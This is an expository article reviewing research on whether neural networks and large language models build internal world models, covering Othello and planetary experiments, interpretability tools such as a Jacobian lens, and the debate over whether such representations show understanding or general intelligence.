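For Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million games. Each network's top-ranked move was then legal more than 99% of the time. The table shows three of these networks, along with untrained copies that were fine-tuned without first training on the games. The last column comes from a separate task, in which the networks learned to predict whether the board held more black or white discs. Mamba-2 is a newer design that, like a recurrent network, keeps a running summary of its input.

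| Network | Respect | Distinguishing | Accuracy on majority colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Transformer, trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82.1% |
| Mamba-2, trained on games | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97.0% |
| Recurrent network, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 75.5% |
| Recurrent network, trained on games | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79.2% |

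Training on games left the transformer's respect score about the same and lowered its distinguishing score. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. The networks did better in a much simpler world, where a marker moves left or right along a line of two to five positions. But according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, "that ability faded fast" as the examples became more complex. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for respect and 0.68 for distinguishing.

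The accuracy column, however, shows that learning to predict moves raised the transformer's accuracy on majority colour by 20 percentage points, so a good deal of what it had learned carried over.

Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better scores on their test also do better on tasks like this one, but their published scores show the opposite. They combine the test's two scores into a ratio, respect / (1 − distinguishing), and report correlations of up to 0.97 with performance on three tasks, without saying whether these are positive or negative. When recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, the correlations between the ratio and accuracy are negative for all three tasks. For example, the trained transformer has a ratio of 1.9 and the untrained one 4.5. The untrained recurrent network has an extreme ratio of about 23, but the correlations stay negative without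 it. This is a serious problem for the Othello scores, because a test of whether networks can reuse what they have learned should give higher scores to the ones that do.

### Two positions with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group positions by which moves they permit. Imagine Othello on a single row of seven squares, with "mine" meaning the discs of the player about to move:

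| Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position A | Empty | Yours | Mine | Yours | Yours | Mine | Empty |
| Position B | Empty | Yours | Mine | Mine | Mine | Mine | Empty |

In both positions, the only legal move is square 1, which traps the disc on square 2. Square 7 is illegal because the disc next to it is the player's own. A network that kept only the legal moves would therefore treat A and B alike and predict the next move perfectly. But it couldn't determine who has more discs, since the opponent leads three to two in A and trails four to one in B.

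The difference also matters one turn later. After the move on square 1, the opponent can play square 7 in A, trapping the disc on square 6. In B, every disc now belongs to one player and the opponent has no legal move. A network that predicts whole games well must therefore be able to recover the difference at some point. A transformer can do so by attending to the earlier moves, so it doesn't need to keep the difference in its activations for the current move.

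To test their suspicion, Vafa and colleagues split the distinguishing score in two. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs of different Othello positions with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different legal moves. All five kinds of network scored lower on the pairs with the same legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned networks to write out the whole board. Boards with mistakes often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board.

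Part of the gap may arise because states that permit the same moves also tend to be similar. On the line of five positions, the three in the middle permit the same moves, but they are also closer together, averaging 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. Similar Othello boards are likely to share legal moves too. A network with an excellent linear representation of the board would tend to give similar boards the same label, and so would show the same gap. It would also get a low distinguishing score overall, because the test assigns unrelated labels to boards that differ by one disc.

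Where the grouping is real, its usefulness depends on the task. It helped TaxiGPT avoid many illegal turns, but it would cause errors in any task that requires information the grouping leaves out.

### Does the test measure the network or the fine-tuning?

A hundred examples is very little, and fine-tuning changes the network that researchers want to measure. The scores depend heavily on the amount of data. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respect and 0.36 for distinguishing. With 500, it scored 0.58 and 0.85. Presumably the copies gave nearly every input the same label when they had few examples. The number of fine-tuning steps mattered much less. These problems don't make the test meaningless, but a single pair of scores is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

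Other fine-tuning experiments had better results. After further training, the model that Xia and colleagues had taught about an invented city could answer a new kind of question about the city's map.

### A network that learns Newton's forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the main published reply, argues that the planetary network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Their network read each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Neighbouring tokens start out unrelated, so the network has to learn from data that they represent nearby places. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the original network's token embeddings with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker, since the law of gravitation requires accurate distances. However, they measured this in the embeddings, and the later layers must recover positions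 far more precisely for the network to predict orbits as well as it does.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller transformers directly on the coordinates. Small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew away, so they added noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to correct for errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could see:

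| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history, the network represented the orbit as Kepler did. With only two positions it represented forces, as Newton did. Two are enough because, over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

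The long history gave more accurate predictions because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training only to predict orbits therefore doesn't favor Newton's method, and the original failure may be due more to the training task than to limits on what transformers can learn.

But this reply doesn't show that the Newtonian network can use its forces for anything new, because the evidence comes from linear probes. A probe could also read the components of the force even if the network had learned nothing further about gravity. Rearranging the formula above gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three successive positions, and the network receives two of these and has to produce the third. The data also contained only one planet at a time around a star of fixed mass, so they don't test the role of mass in Newton's law.

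### From small networks to language models

Each of these networks was trained on one kind of data, and a large language model might behave differently. Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment on three leading models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt gave 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, but didn't identify these values as forces. The models had to predict the values at the remaining positions.

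A solver who suspects an inverse-square law needs only one of the ten values to predict the missing one. In the published example, the value at position (−26.04, −7.08) is 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ and the squared distance, r², is 728.2. Multiplying them gives a constant of 0.0212. At the last position, r² is 656.5, and dividing the constant by it shows that the missing value should be about 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The models had surely read about Newton's law many times, but most of their predictions were poor. The formulas that best matched the answers from o3 and Gemini made the force proportional to one of the masses and left out distance. The test used only five solar systems, so this result is suggestive at best. It also doesn't show whether the models failed to recognize the problem or were unable to solve it.

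Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) separate these steps much better in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They gave language models a long random walk through a hidden grid whose cells were named with ordinary words, so "city" might be next to "wing". Core Francisco Park and others had found in 2025 that as a model reads such a walk, its activations for the words come to mirror the layout of the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, then tested whether the models could use the layout.

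After the walk, the prompt contained up to ten examples of a rule, such as "go two cells down", each written only as a pair of words. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On a four-by-four grid, the open models answered correctly about 40% of the time for both one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, this is barely better than the 33% expected from picking one of the word's neighbours in the walk at random.

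Some models scored above 75% on the same grid when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The layout was also in the activations, but less distinct for the words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. Neither longer walks nor examples of the whole task helped.

In a simpler experiment, the models could reliably name a valid next cell when the walk was in their own reply and they only had to continue it. They struggled when the same walk was in the user's message, with only a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, although their activations reflected the grid equally well. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely "inert", meaning that a probe can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task.

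They also tested models that write out their reasoning: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Some did much better than the open models when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the layout, so they were able to learn the rule. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, helped but didn't bring them to full accuracy. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show what the best models can do now. Results on this one puzzle also can't settle how language models reason with their internal representations in general.

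### Training for a more useful state

If transformers can postpone working out the state by looking back at earlier tokens, changing the training objective might make them keep it in their activations. Teoh and colleagues, whose taxi models kept better track of their position, do this with next-latent prediction. During training, a small extra network g has to predict the transformer's next final-layer activation from the current one and the token that comes next:

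h_{t+1} ≈ g(h_t, x_{t+1})

Here h_t is the activation after t tokens and x_{t+1} is the next token. The transformer trains on this objective and ordinary next-token prediction together, and developers can discard the extra network after training.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, h_t contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future. The probabilities for the next token can be computed from h_t, then h_{t+1} from h_t and that token, and so on to the end. In the seven-square game, the activations for positions A and B would have to differ. If they were the same, the move on square 1 would lead to the same next activation from both, and the network couldn't predict that the opponent has a legal move in only one of them.

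Multi-token prediction, a simpler approach, trains a model to predict several future tokens at once. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* shows that it makes the activations for histories that lead to the same future more similar. This is often useful, but it can also blur differences that matter. Suppose the data contain only the routes A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a simple model to predict two steps ahead also strengthens the step from A to D, which never occurs in the data.

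On artificial street maps, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the probability of such illegal shortcuts from 0.002% to 0.013%. The paper's remedy, which ties the predictions to the model's later activations, reduced it to 0.008%. On the Manhattan taxi data, where compression hardly improved, predicting eight tokens and applying the remedy lowered distinction precision from 0.357 to 0.285, so the model became worse at telling situations apart.

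Teoh and colleagues found larger gains on puzzles. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and the test targets were not in the training data. A model with ordinary training solved 33.1% of the problems, while one trained to predict activations eight steps ahead (next-latent prediction) solved 58.7%. Multi-token prediction over the same distance solved 57.3%, so most of the gain came from looking further ahead. Predicting activations had a clearer advantage when both methods looked only one extra step ahead, with 54.8% solved compared with 39.2% for multi-token prediction.

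These puzzles test new cases of a familiar task, which is easier than using a learned state to answer a new kind of question. The benefit also nearly disappeared on ordinary text. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, next-latent prediction raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 58.82% to 59.21% and made next-token prediction slightly worse. Teoh and colleagues suggest that a bigger improvement might require larger models.

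## Do large language models reason with their internal representations?

Some questions depend on a fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model could do the same, or it could have learned only that "Austin" is a likely word after "Dallas" and "capital". Small networks often fail to apply a learned world state to a new task, so it matters whether large models can use the result of one internal step in the next.

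### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. The researchers built a replacement model, which uses features that people can interpret in place of the original neurons, and graphed how the features affect each other. "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that make the model name a capital. Together, these raised the probability of "Austin". The graph also had a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to combine two-step recall with a memorized association.

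Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by editing the original model. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, describes a similar test with the prompt "the opposite of small is". Replacing the representation of "antonym" with that of "synonym" made the model answer "little". These edits are good evidence of an intermediate step, but they were tested on a selection of prompts, so they don't show how often the model works this way.

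### A lens for unspoken words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate steps more systematically in newer Claude models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text. A linear probe, by contrast, tests for a fact that the researcher chooses.

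To build the lens for one layer, they measured how a tiny change to the activation there would change the final activations for the current token and all later ones. They averaged the results over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is a final activation. J is a table of numbers, each of which shows how much one entry of h_final changes, on average, when one entry of h increases slightly. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and apply the model's own last step, the unembedding U:

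scores = U × norm(Jh)

The norm step rescales the activation, as the model does. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. In any single text, a concept may affect the output in a way specific to that text, so averaging across texts helps isolate the general tendency to mention the concept.

The lens also gives each token a direction in the activations, which researchers can use to intervene on the model. Suppose an activation is (5, 1, 3), and the directions for "spider" and "ant" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Swapping the two concepts changes the activation to (1, 5, 3). Real directions overlap, so the researchers first calculate the amounts of the two directions that together best fit the activation, then swap those amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

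There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough token directions could produce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore consider only sums of a few directions, usually at most 25. They call the set of such sums the J-space, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

### Swapping an intermediate step

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

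The lens method did not guarantee this result, because it chooses the direction for "spider" to make the model more likely to write "spider", regardless of any connection to numbers of legs. Over 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept for a random one of the same kind produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

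But the direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", so the swap could be editing the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as expected if the model uses that concept to compute the answer.

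Neel Nanda, who found that Othello-GPT represents the board linearly and now leads a Google DeepMind team, considers a related explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a general direction for "French" to one for "capital city" and get Paris without first identifying the country. Nanda thinks the timing results are evidence against this. However, when he repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer and swapping the intermediate concept worked about equally well on some prompts, which makes the simpler explanation harder to rule out for those prompts.

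Other examples involve more than recalling facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the edit affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. In Opus 4.5, the lens showed the result of each step in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 at successively later layers: 21, then 42, then 49.

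Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the lens had found the part of a representation that affects the model's answers. They built a probe direction without the lens by averaging activations over several prompts that implied the same intermediate concept. They split this direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. On 90 questions, swapping the J-space part produced the new answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when they held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, so the remainder seems to work mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. Much of what a probe finds may therefore have little to do with how the model uses a fact.

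### One representation, several tasks

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether different computations share the same representation by making the same swap in prompts about different facts. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers for the capital, main language and continent to those of China.

They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four kinds of question for each. The swap made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength. Most failures came when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Countries worked best and number words worst, possibly because the model calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or because its representation of a number differs from the direction that makes it write the number's name. The experiment shows that several computations can share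 one representation, but not that they usually do.

The same edit can also change one task and leave another alone. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations for the question that followed:

| Task | Without the swap | With the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
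| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model must still have encoded that the passage was Spanish in a form the swap didn't change. Results on eight passages followed the same pattern.

An experiment on line lengths found a similar split. When the model only had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no character counts appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, the counts appeared, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. The same edit did not change where the model broke its lines.

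### Removing the J-space

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest token directions from each activation across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to write next, since removing those would have blocked the answer. The strongest version of this edit cut accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most predictions of ordinary text changed much less.

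The edit barely affected sentiment classification, finding answers in a given passage, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Translation, analogies and summaries got much worse, and the edited Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the unedited Haiku 4.5 on them. A good exam score therefore doesn't show that a model relies on this kind of internal reasoning.

The model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

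### What the lens leaves out

The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a more abstract idea may not appear clearly. Some of the words it lists make no sense to the researchers. The lens also shows little in the first third of the network, which may mean that the model has not yet formed these representations or that the lens can't detect them.

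A list of words also omits how the concepts relate to each other, which seriously limits its use in finding a world model. A lens that shows "cup", "table" and "above" doesn't show which object is on top. The model may represent that relation in some other way, but the lens alone can't recover it.

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a workspace, meaning a shared store that many processes can read from and write to. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness, but they take no position on whether language models have subjective experience. In the invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors question how far the comparison holds. In the traditional theory, a workspace sends information to all of a system's specialized modules. Gurnee and colleagues found that J-space directions have broad effects on later computations, but did not show that the rest of the model consists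 of specialized modules.

Nanda is convinced that large models have a working memory for intermediate results, and replicated the paper's main claims on Qwen. He is less sure about the finer details of that memory's structure, and expects the lens to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. Anthropic has since addressed part of this problem with the J++ lens, an improved version described in an October 2026 update. It groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that make the average noisy. In results Anthropic calls preliminary, it finds intermediate steps more reliably.

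### When "attack" means "pick up"

The models in these experiments already knew the concepts from training. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model has to work out new meanings during a long chain of written reasoning. They used QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length before answering.

The task was BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. A version called Mystery BlocksWorld keeps the rules but replaces the names with unrelated words, so the solver can no longer rely on what the words usually mean. For example, "pick up" might become "attack", and "block A is on block B" might become "A craves B".

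QwQ-32B solved 96% of 300 ordinary puzzles, but only 35% of the same puzzles under one set of new names. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of similar size without the training for long reasoning, fell from 38% to zero. Across 15 sets of names, QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new names suggested a different coherent story, such as planting and harvesting. When the names were random strings, it identified the puzzle as BlocksWorld, probably because its training data included a version, so the researchers left that set out of their analysis.

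For each action, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the model's activations at the action's name and subtracted the average over all actions. They repeated this every 200 tokens of reasoning. Representations of the same action under different names became more alike until about 7,000 tokens, and representations of different actions became more distinct. By then, the model's representation of "attack", which stood for picking up a block, had become more like its representations of other names for that action.

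This could partly reflect how the words appear in the text. Stacking and unstacking each involve two blocks, while picking up and putting down each involve one. The representations of "stack" and "unstack" were closer to each other than to those of the other two actions. A model could learn this pattern from the form of the sentences without learning what the actions do.

The researchers therefore tested whether the new representations help. They took them from late in successful solutions and added them early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500:

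new activation = ⅔ × old activation + ⅓ × late representation

They then rescaled the result to the old activation's length. Accuracy improved by up to about 10 percentage points in some cases, but by less on average. Representations averaged over all the sets of names helped more than those from a single set, which suggests the useful part doesn't depend on any particular word.

Adding random vectors in early layers also improved accuracy, perhaps by weakening the words' usual meanings. From layer 20 onwards, the late representations did better than random vectors, so the evidence that their content matters comes from those layers. Even with the best choice of layers, subtracting the representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The model also kept reasonable accuracy when a single vector replaced the representations of all four actions,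 so it can apparently get much of the necessary information from elsewhere, such as the rest of the text.

Steering therefore has a real but modest effect. It also targets what the actions mean rather than where the blocks are, and the researchers didn't test whether each representation encodes when an action is allowed or what it changes. A model could represent "pick up" better and still lose track of how the blocks are stacked.

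When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ's written reasoning to the base model from which it was trained, the base model's representations changed in much the same way as QwQ's, though slightly more slowly. They had expected this adaptation to help explain why reasoning models do better, but the training for long reasoning doesn't seem to have created the ability to adapt. They suggest that it instead makes the model tend to write enough text for the adaptation to happen and be useful.

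### Variables without algorithms

Nanda distinguishes between finding the variables a model stores and finding the algorithm that computes them. The Jacobian lens finds variables. It can show 21 and then 42 in the middle of a calculation, but not how the model added 4 and 17. Researchers can infer some steps from the order in which the values appear and from the effects of edits, but they can't tell from the values whether the model applied a general method or a collection of heuristics, which is also the question in dispute over Othello-GPT.

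For large models, nobody has closed this gap. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed for one, but has shifted towards work that could improve safety within 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

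Some newer tools translate activations into ordinary sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, not true descriptions, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that such tools may add details that aren't in the activations.

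*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding the mechanisms themselves. It argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for many confusing neurons, and that researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network were easy to interpret, but with ordinary improvements to the network's design, 99% to 100% were. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and even with readable neurons, researchers would still need to work out how the neurons work together, as in Othello-GPT.

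## Does a linear world model count as evidence of general intelligence?

Researchers have found representations of whole game boards and street maps in small networks, and of intermediate steps such as "spider" in large ones. How strongly this counts as evidence of general intelligence depends on how often systems without general intelligence contain the same representations. The public argument has instead mostly been about whether such representations amount to understanding.

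### Prediction as understanding

In March 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that a system trained to predict what people write might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that this reality includes people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor could deduce them. He said it could then work out what someone with far greater mental ability would do, even if no such person had ever lived.

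Training rewards accurate prediction of text like the training data, and shortcuts can provide most of that accuracy. The taxi models trained on shortest paths chose legal turns more than 99% of the time, although researchers could edit the position reliably at only a small share of intersections. Even perfect prediction would guarantee the right answers only for situations that occur in the data. By definition, the data don't include a person of unprecedented ability, so this part of Sutskever's argument depends on the model generalizing well, which is the point in dispute.

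Text could still teach a model more than a static map. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text is full of events, actions and consequences, so what a model learns depends on which part it has to predict. Continuing "She dropped the glass and it" requires predicting the result of an action, while continuing "The glass broke because she" requires inferring the action from the result. Next-token prediction can therefore train a model to predict what happens next, as the stricter definition of a world model requires, but the model isn't guaranteed to learn this in a general form.

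In his letter *Does AI Understand the World?*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng grants that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, but considers the work on Othello-GPT a "compelling demonstration" that language models figure out what the world is like instead of blindly repeating words. He has little doubt that models trained on ordinary text do the same, because he finds it hard to explain otherwise why a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages.

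Ng concludes only that language models understand the world to some extent. His inference from Othello to text is weak, because one small board determined the legal moves in every game Othello-GPT saw, and ordinary text has no equivalent. The example about languages is better evidence of generality, since the model applies what it learned in one setting to another. But this transfer might require only shared representations of words with the same meaning, without any model of the situations they describe.

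Sutskever later said in Patel's *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also told Patel that he found it confusing that they did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind. These remarks are compatible with his earlier view, since a model could understand much of what produced its training text and still cope badly with new situations. But coping with new situations is a large part of what general intelligence means.

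### The doubters

Gary Marcus, who dismissed the map in Llama-2 as mere correlation, defines a world model as a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representation of some set of things in the world (Marcus, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, 2025). An ant has one, since it keeps a running record of its location as it wanders and can then walk straight home. So does a traditional chess program, which updates its board after every move. Marcus argues that language models have nothing comparable. Nobody can point to the place where a model stores all its information about a particular person, and ChatGPT may describe the American comedian Harry Shearer as British one day and American another.

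Marcus called Othello the only solid result he had seen, and wrote that as far as he knew nobody had managed the same in a more complicated game. Karvonen had already done so with chess in 2024, reading the board from a network's activations and changing the network's moves by editing the encoded board. Marcus's complaint about general-purpose models is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how reliably they use the information they encode. However, his examples are all mistakes in the models' output, which don't show that the world model is missing. TaxiGPT, for example, had an accurate map but made illegal turns because it failed to track its location.

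Scott Alexander had answered an earlier version of this argument on the blog Astral Codex Ten before GPT-4 came out. Marcus had taken GPT-3's strange mistakes as a sign that it lacked any model of the world. Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% of them right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He suggested that world models in people also develop gradually out of simpler pattern-matching, so failures at one stage don't rule out later success. The result from one child is only anecdotal, but the general point is sound. Partial success doesn't guarantee further progress, either.

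Melanie Mitchell accepts more of the evidence than Marcus does. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she is persuaded that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board, but she finds no strong evidence yet of abstract world models in large language models.

Mitchell also suggests why language models might not need general world models. People have limited working memory, speed and energy, so they can't learn enormous numbers of specific rules and have to find general ones. A network with a vast number of parameters has less need to. If she is right, making models larger could reduce the need for a general world model. But larger models usually also train on more varied text, and no collection of specific rules could cover everything people write about, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

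Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares researchers looking for world models to the blind men in the parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and mistake it for a whole snake, tree or rope. In this account, researchers hope for a coherent model and find only disconnected rules of thumb. The comparison is misleading for Othello, because probes recovered nearly the whole board, and the many local rules are in how the network computes and uses it. The parable fits the shortest-path taxi models better, because they had only a patchy record of the taxi's position and their performance collapsed when they had to make detours.

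Quanta Magazine also reports a disagreement about how to build world models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that world models will form inside neural networks given enough video, simulations and other data besides text. Yann LeCun thinks they will require an entirely new kind of system that isn't generative, meaning it doesn't work by producing the next piece of text or video. If LeCun is right, a linear map in a language model is a by-product of a design unsuited to building world models.

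Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. They accept that probes find real structure in language models, but point out that nothing in the training objective forces this structure to be consistent or to update correctly when something happens. To test this, they invented a game called FLUX, whose rules are written entirely in ordinary language. Language models won about 11% of their games, and often lost track of the state or attempted invalid moves. Reinforcement-learning agents that could read the exact state of the game won about 79%. But these agents had also trained on the game, while the language models played from a description, so the gap reflects both access to the exact state and practice.

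### What a general agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued instead that intelligent machines don't need internal models, because "the world is its own best model" and they can keep looking at it and react.

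Their theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. The agent can always see the current state, and there is a way to get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then press the switch", or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy

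P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is the maximum failure rate. Given these assumptions, someone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate every P in that world. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button sometimes releases a can of drink, and the researchers want to estimate how often from the agent's behaviour. They set a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. It can first turn left, and succeed if at most 30 of its next 100 presses release a can, or first turn right, and succeed if more than 30 do. A competent agent will choose the option more likely to succeed. The researchers repeat this with other thresholds and note where the agent's choice switches. If it switches near 30, the probability is about 0.3. The agent's choices contain this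 information even if nobody can find it in the activations.

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect at goals of depth 51. Reducing this bound to 0.01 requires a depth of 5,001. If the agent instead fails 75% of the time, the error at depth 51 is at most 0.2. The theorem is much weaker for rare events. If the probability is 0.001, a perfect agent at depth 51 could be wrong by about 0.006, which is six times the true value.

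Richens and colleagues also prove that even an optimal agent's behaviour needn't reveal anything about these probabilities if the agent pursues only goals that it must achieve with its next step. They then tested agents in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

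Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem to agents that choose their actions partly at random and can't see the whole state. For agents that act partly at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem requires an agent to be good at far fewer goals than its original statement suggests. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) deals with agents that are competent at only some goals, as real ones are. Several different worlds can then be consistent with the same behaviour, so behaviour alone is enough to recover only the parts of the world model that matter most for the agent's success, such as a doorway that every route passes through.

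### Why the theorem doesn't work in reverse

The theorem shows that a general agent must have a world model, but it doesn't show the converse. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a world model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly. The closest thing to a converse is that an accurate model of how a world changes contains enough information to work out a good course of action for any well-defined goal in that world. But a system still has to work out that course of action, which may be far harder than storing the model. For example, someone can know the rules of chess, which fit on a page and determine the result of every move, and still play badly.

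"General" also has a narrow meaning here. It describes an agent that can achieve many goals in one fixed world, which might have only 20 states, rather than one that can cope with many domains. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one, because the agent must also know what causes what.

The theorem also uses the stricter definition of a world model, which requires predicting what each action leads to, while a linear probe usually reads only the current state. The model that Richens and colleagues describe needn't be linear, and it might not be in any one place in the network. A general agent could therefore have such a model even if every linear probe failed.

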